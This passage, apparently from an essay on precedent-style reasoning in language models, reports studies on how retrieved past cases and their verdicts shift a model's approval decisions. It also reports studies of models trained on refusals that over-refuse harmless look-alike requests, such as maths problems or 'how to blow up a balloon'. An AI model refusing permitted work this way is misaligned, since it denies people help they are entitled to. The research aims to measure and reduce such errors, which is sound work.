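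The main experiment used 65 such requests under nine public policies, including eBay's buyer guarantee and US rules on tax penalties. All were close calls, meaning DeepSeek had approved each one in some of four trial decisions and denied it in others. For each request, the person who wrote the cases also wrote six near-copies with one to five details changed. The rules favoured approving three of them and denying the other three. DeepSeek then decided each request beside one of these sets of three, with the verdicts marked APPROVE, marked DENY or left out. The table gives the share of requests it approved. Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1%.

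| Verdict shown on the past cases | Their facts favour approval | Their facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The label effect is the rise in approvals when the same past cases are labelled APPROVE instead of DENY. It is 38.5 points in the left column and 44.9 in the right, an average of 41.7. The facts contrast, which uses only the middle row, is the approval rate beside approvable cases minus the rate beside deniable ones. It is −26.2 points before rounding. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on the same requests, with a label effect of 32.7 points and a facts contrast of −21.0. Yao and colleagues measured only the label effect for Claude Haiku 5.5, using policies of invented organisations, and found 30.9 points.

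Reasoning before answering reduced the label effect but didn't remove it. On the invented policies, the effect fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points when DeepSeek reasoned first. Part of that drop may have come from DeepSeek becoming stricter in general, since reasoning also cut its approval rate when it saw no past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%.

### Why approvable cases lower approval

Compared with a lookup that returned nothing, retrieving approvable past cases without their verdicts lowered approval of a similar request by 22.3 points. Retrieving deniable cases without their verdicts raised it by 6.7 points, which could be chance. Most of the facts contrast therefore comes from the approvable cases.

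The model might be right to approve less often. For example, if three past customers each played for under two hours, it is easier to notice that this one played for three hours. If such comparisons reveal real defects in requests, they should mainly lower approval of requests that deserve denial. To test this, three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The facts contrast was −24.6 points on the 19 requests they would approve and −23.3 on the 20 they would deny (they found too little information in the remaining one). So the facts of past cases also made DeepSeek less likely to approve requests that people would approve. But with so few requests, the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 25 points in either direction.

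Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. Under discriminative inference, the model works out from the approvable cases what the request lacks and counts this against the request, whether or not the rules make it decisive. Under a contrast bias, an ordinary request looks weak beside good cases. If the approvable cases met a rule unrelated to the request's shortcomings, discriminative inference predicts they would have no effect, while a contrast bias predicts the usual drop. The experiment included too few such cases to distinguish between the two explanations.

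Which explanation is right matters for stored moral cases. A model that compares N with S and detects that the mother in N can manage her own affairs is judging relevance as it should. A model with a contrast bias would also give less support to helping in F after reading S, although nearly the same reasons support helping in both.

### Near-copies have the most influence

In another run, Yao and colleagues replaced each request's near-copies with those written for a different request under the same policy. The label effect fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. The facts contrast changed much less, from −29.0 to −22.3. The borrowed cases also differed in their facts and in the rules that decided them, so the weaker resemblance may not explain the whole drop in the label effect.

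This makes near disanalogies a problem. Embedding search ranks the closest texts first whether or not they share the deciding fact, and the verdicts on those texts seem to have the most influence. Even correct verdicts can do damage. In the bottom right cell of the table above, the near-copies deserved denial because of details that the request didn't have, but showing them with their correct verdicts still cut approvals from 55.1% to 28.7%.

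The effect on S and N might be milder. Their closest equivalent is the top left cell, where approvable near-copies carry a correct APPROVE. The approval rate there was 44.1%, lower than without past cases, because the facts lowered approval more than the verdicts raised it. If that carried over, reading S would make a model slightly less willing to help in N, and the greater danger would be to acceptable prompts that look like stored refusals. A system that only counts verdicts would lose the protection that the facts of S provide.

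Far analogies face the opposite problem. S looks no more like F than the borrowed cases looked like the requests, and probably less. Even if a search found S and a judge accepted it, its verdict might barely affect a model that didn't have to follow it. This is a reason to make accepted precedents binding, if the judge is good.

#### Decisions that look settled

The label effect was small on requests that weren't close calls. Yao and colleagues tested 72 of these, mostly ones that DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, and found an effect of 4.0 points, just short of statistical significance. But they had no near-copies for these requests and used borrowed cases, which had produced an effect of only 11.5 points on the close calls in the same test.

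Luna's results are less reassuring. Without past cases, it gave the same verdict all six times on 45 of the 65 requests. Switching the verdicts on near-copies still changed approval on those 45 by 27.2 points, so a decision that is stable without past cases may change when a very similar case is present. DeepSeek also judged 24 requests that needed one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a limit. It got 79.9% right without past cases, 93.8% with correctly marked ones and 81.2% with wrongly marked ones, but the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

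Researchers noticed this kind of copying in much older models. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, had models classify product reviews as good or bad after seeing labelled examples. When one example was identical to the new review but had the wrong label, GPT-J repeated the wrong label 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that a single exact match among ten examples had limited influence, but models copied the label perfectly when the match appeared four times. So three near-copies with the same verdict are a severe test, and a shortlist with mixed verdicts would probably sway a model less.

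In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained models on prompts that contained worked examples. When the examples always resembled the task, the models became somewhat more likely to copy an answer from an example that didn't fit. Mixing similar and unrelated examples prevented this. The tasks were translation, database queries and command parsing, so it is a guess that a model trained to use stored moral cases would also benefit from seeing some that don't apply.

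### Deciding the stored cases again

Some stored verdicts will be wrong, and one safeguard is to have a model decide each retrieved case afresh from its facts before anyone relies on it. Yao and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the verdicts in a collection of 468 cases. Their preset goal was to cut the resulting shift in decisions by at least 70%. The four versions they tried cut it by 31 to 50%, and even those reductions could be due to chance.

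That measure also counted the checking model's own mistakes. An unplanned analysis measured only how far decisions moved toward the reversed verdicts. The table gives this shift, in points, when a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, either at random or among the cases the search ranked highest.

| What the deciding model saw | Errors at random | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored verdicts | 18.3 | 40.2 |
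| Stored verdicts, with an instruction to re-derive them | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Facts without verdicts | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Verdicts decided afresh (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

The last row is a useful baseline because a model that saw no past cases can't have copied a wrong verdict. Deciding the cases afresh brought the shift below that baseline in both columns. Telling the model to re-derive the verdicts had almost no effect when the errors were in the top-ranked cases, which it would see most often.

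The safeguard has a drawback even when the records are clean. Final decisions made with it differed from those made with the stored verdicts 22 to 30% of the time, compared with 15% when the same decision was repeated. It also can't help when the stored case is a bad match but its own verdict is right. A model that decides S afresh will correctly answer "help", and the system will still show that verdict beside N.

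### Cases absorbed in training

Developers also use judged cases as training examples. In safety training, a model typically learns from harmful requests paired with refusals, then applies what it learned without looking up cases. Matching still goes wrong when the model over-refuses, rejecting harmless requests that resemble harmful ones on the surface. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

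Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples, which they call refusal triggers. One example is a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Training links the refusal to the whole request, including the cabinet, the documents and the office. To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. The example became a request about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely.

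GPT-4o then reworded each trigger to three degrees. The mildest rewording changes only the phrasing, the next may drop one element, and the loosest may drop several, leaving a general question about obtaining documents safely in an office. The table shows refusal rates on these harmless requests for a Llama 3 model whose safeguards other developers had removed.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and ordinary answers |
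|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| New phrasing | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained only on refusals rejected nearly everything, so we can learn little from it about resemblance. The last column is more informative because refusals there fall as the wording moves away from the training example. The loosest rewordings are also vaguer and sound more innocent, which could explain some of the fall. In a second model, Llama 2, refusals fell from 22.2% to 3.2% over the same steps even before the new training.

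#### Harmless neighbours as a remedy

The usual way to limit over-refusal is to add ordinary requests with helpful answers to the safety training data. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 of these with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. The Llama 3 model's refusals fell from 57.2% to 21.1% on a set of everyday requests, and from 95.8% to 1.0% on school mathematics problems. But it also complied with 8.0% of the harmful requests in one standard test, up from 1.4%, and it still refused everyday requests at a rate well above the 5% measured before safety training.

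Resemblance in topic can't explain why a model would refuse 96% of school mathematics problems. Xue and colleagues point out that generic phrases such as "Can you help me" can also become triggers, but it seems just as likely that the model became more inclined to refuse in general. A variation on the remedy gives better evidence for resemblance. When the researchers built the harmless examples from looser rewordings, refusals of everyday requests rose again to between 54.6% and 60.3%. The remedy worked well only when the harmless examples stayed close to the harmful ones, as near disanalogies do.

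López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested such pairs on a model meant to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about the same politics. A version trained only to refuse also rejected 74% of the safe prompts in a standard over-refusal test, up from 2%. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of harmful requests. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the harmless member fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful member fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Answering many more harmless requests in exchange for a few more harmful ones is a good trade for most purposes, though the evidence comes from one topic and one 8-billion-parameter model.

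The wording of the training answers also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") and the reason that follows it. A Llama model trained on both parts answered 39% of the harmless look-alikes in a standard test. Among those it refused was a request to explain how to blow up a balloon, apparently because it had learned to refuse requests about blowing up a house. The same model trained on the reasons alone answered 71%. It complied with slightly more harmful requests on one test (6% instead of 2%) and no more on another. The model answered 80% of the look-alikes when its training reasons named the requested action and 66% when they were general. This fits the reason model of precedent, which would suggest that a verdict stored with its reason is a better guide to new cases than a bare verdict.

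### Closeness inside the model

If learned cases influence a model through resemblance, that resemblance should be visible in its activations. Xue and colleagues compared pairs of requests by computing the cosine similarity of their last-token activations in every layer from the 15th onwards and averaging the results. For each everyday request, they then found the 5 to 20 nearest refusal triggers. Requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than requests it accepted.

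This approach comes from research on moral judgement, including *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). That study links how close cases are in a model's internal representations to the model's moral judgements, and its scores for judgements range from 0.97 to 0.998. Taken at face value, this suggests that a model trained on moral examples judges a new case by its resemblance to those examples, much as a nearest-neighbour search would.

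Scores this high are weaker evidence than they look. The model computes its answer from the activations at the last position, and the later layers are nearest to that answer. Two cases about to receive the same verdict will tend to look alike there, however the model reached it. S and F could still be close because the model detected that neither owner can act, but as with the probes for legal factors, a pattern in the activations doesn't show what causes the answer. The study also covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and cases with a single moral foundation, so it leaves out conflicts between, say, care and loyalty.

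In a follow-up, some of the same researchers tried to make models depend less on resemblance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, argue that training a model to go straight from a situation to a judgement generalises poorly because people can describe morally equivalent situations in many different ways. They trained small models to first write out the action, its consequences, the moral foundations involved and the speaker's attitude. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 23,500 examples chose the right one of three judgements 76.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% with generic step-by-step reasoning and 24.9% with direct training. Guessing would score about 33%, so the direct version must have had some further problem, and the ten-point gain over generic reasoning is a fairer measure of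 the method's benefit. The examples were also the easier ones, on which all the annotators had agreed.

### Striking a case out

When a system looks cases up, anyone can read the list of cases it used. If S is a bad match for N, a reviewer can remove it from the list for N, rerun the decision and keep S in the collection for F. Yao and colleagues attributed six approvals of the Steam request to three lines of text this way. A system could automate this check by deciding each prompt with and without the retrieved cases and passing the prompt to a person when the answers differ. It would need several runs of each version because close calls vary between runs.

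Nobody can remove a case this way once the model has absorbed it in training. Deleting the filing-cabinet request from the training data has no effect until developers retrain the model, and nothing in a refusal identifies the examples that led to it. Developers can add counterexamples, but these change the model for every later prompt, including harmful ones, as the small rises in harmful compliance show.

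A system that retrieves cases can still be influenced by the cases it was trained on, because the model that reads the shortlist has also had safety training. Suppose that training included many refusals to people who wanted to get into someone else's email. The model might then refuse a new prompt that closely resembles S, even when the shortlist includes S and its verdict, "help". A reviewer could not find the cause by removing retrieved cases, since the model would still refuse whichever ones were removed.
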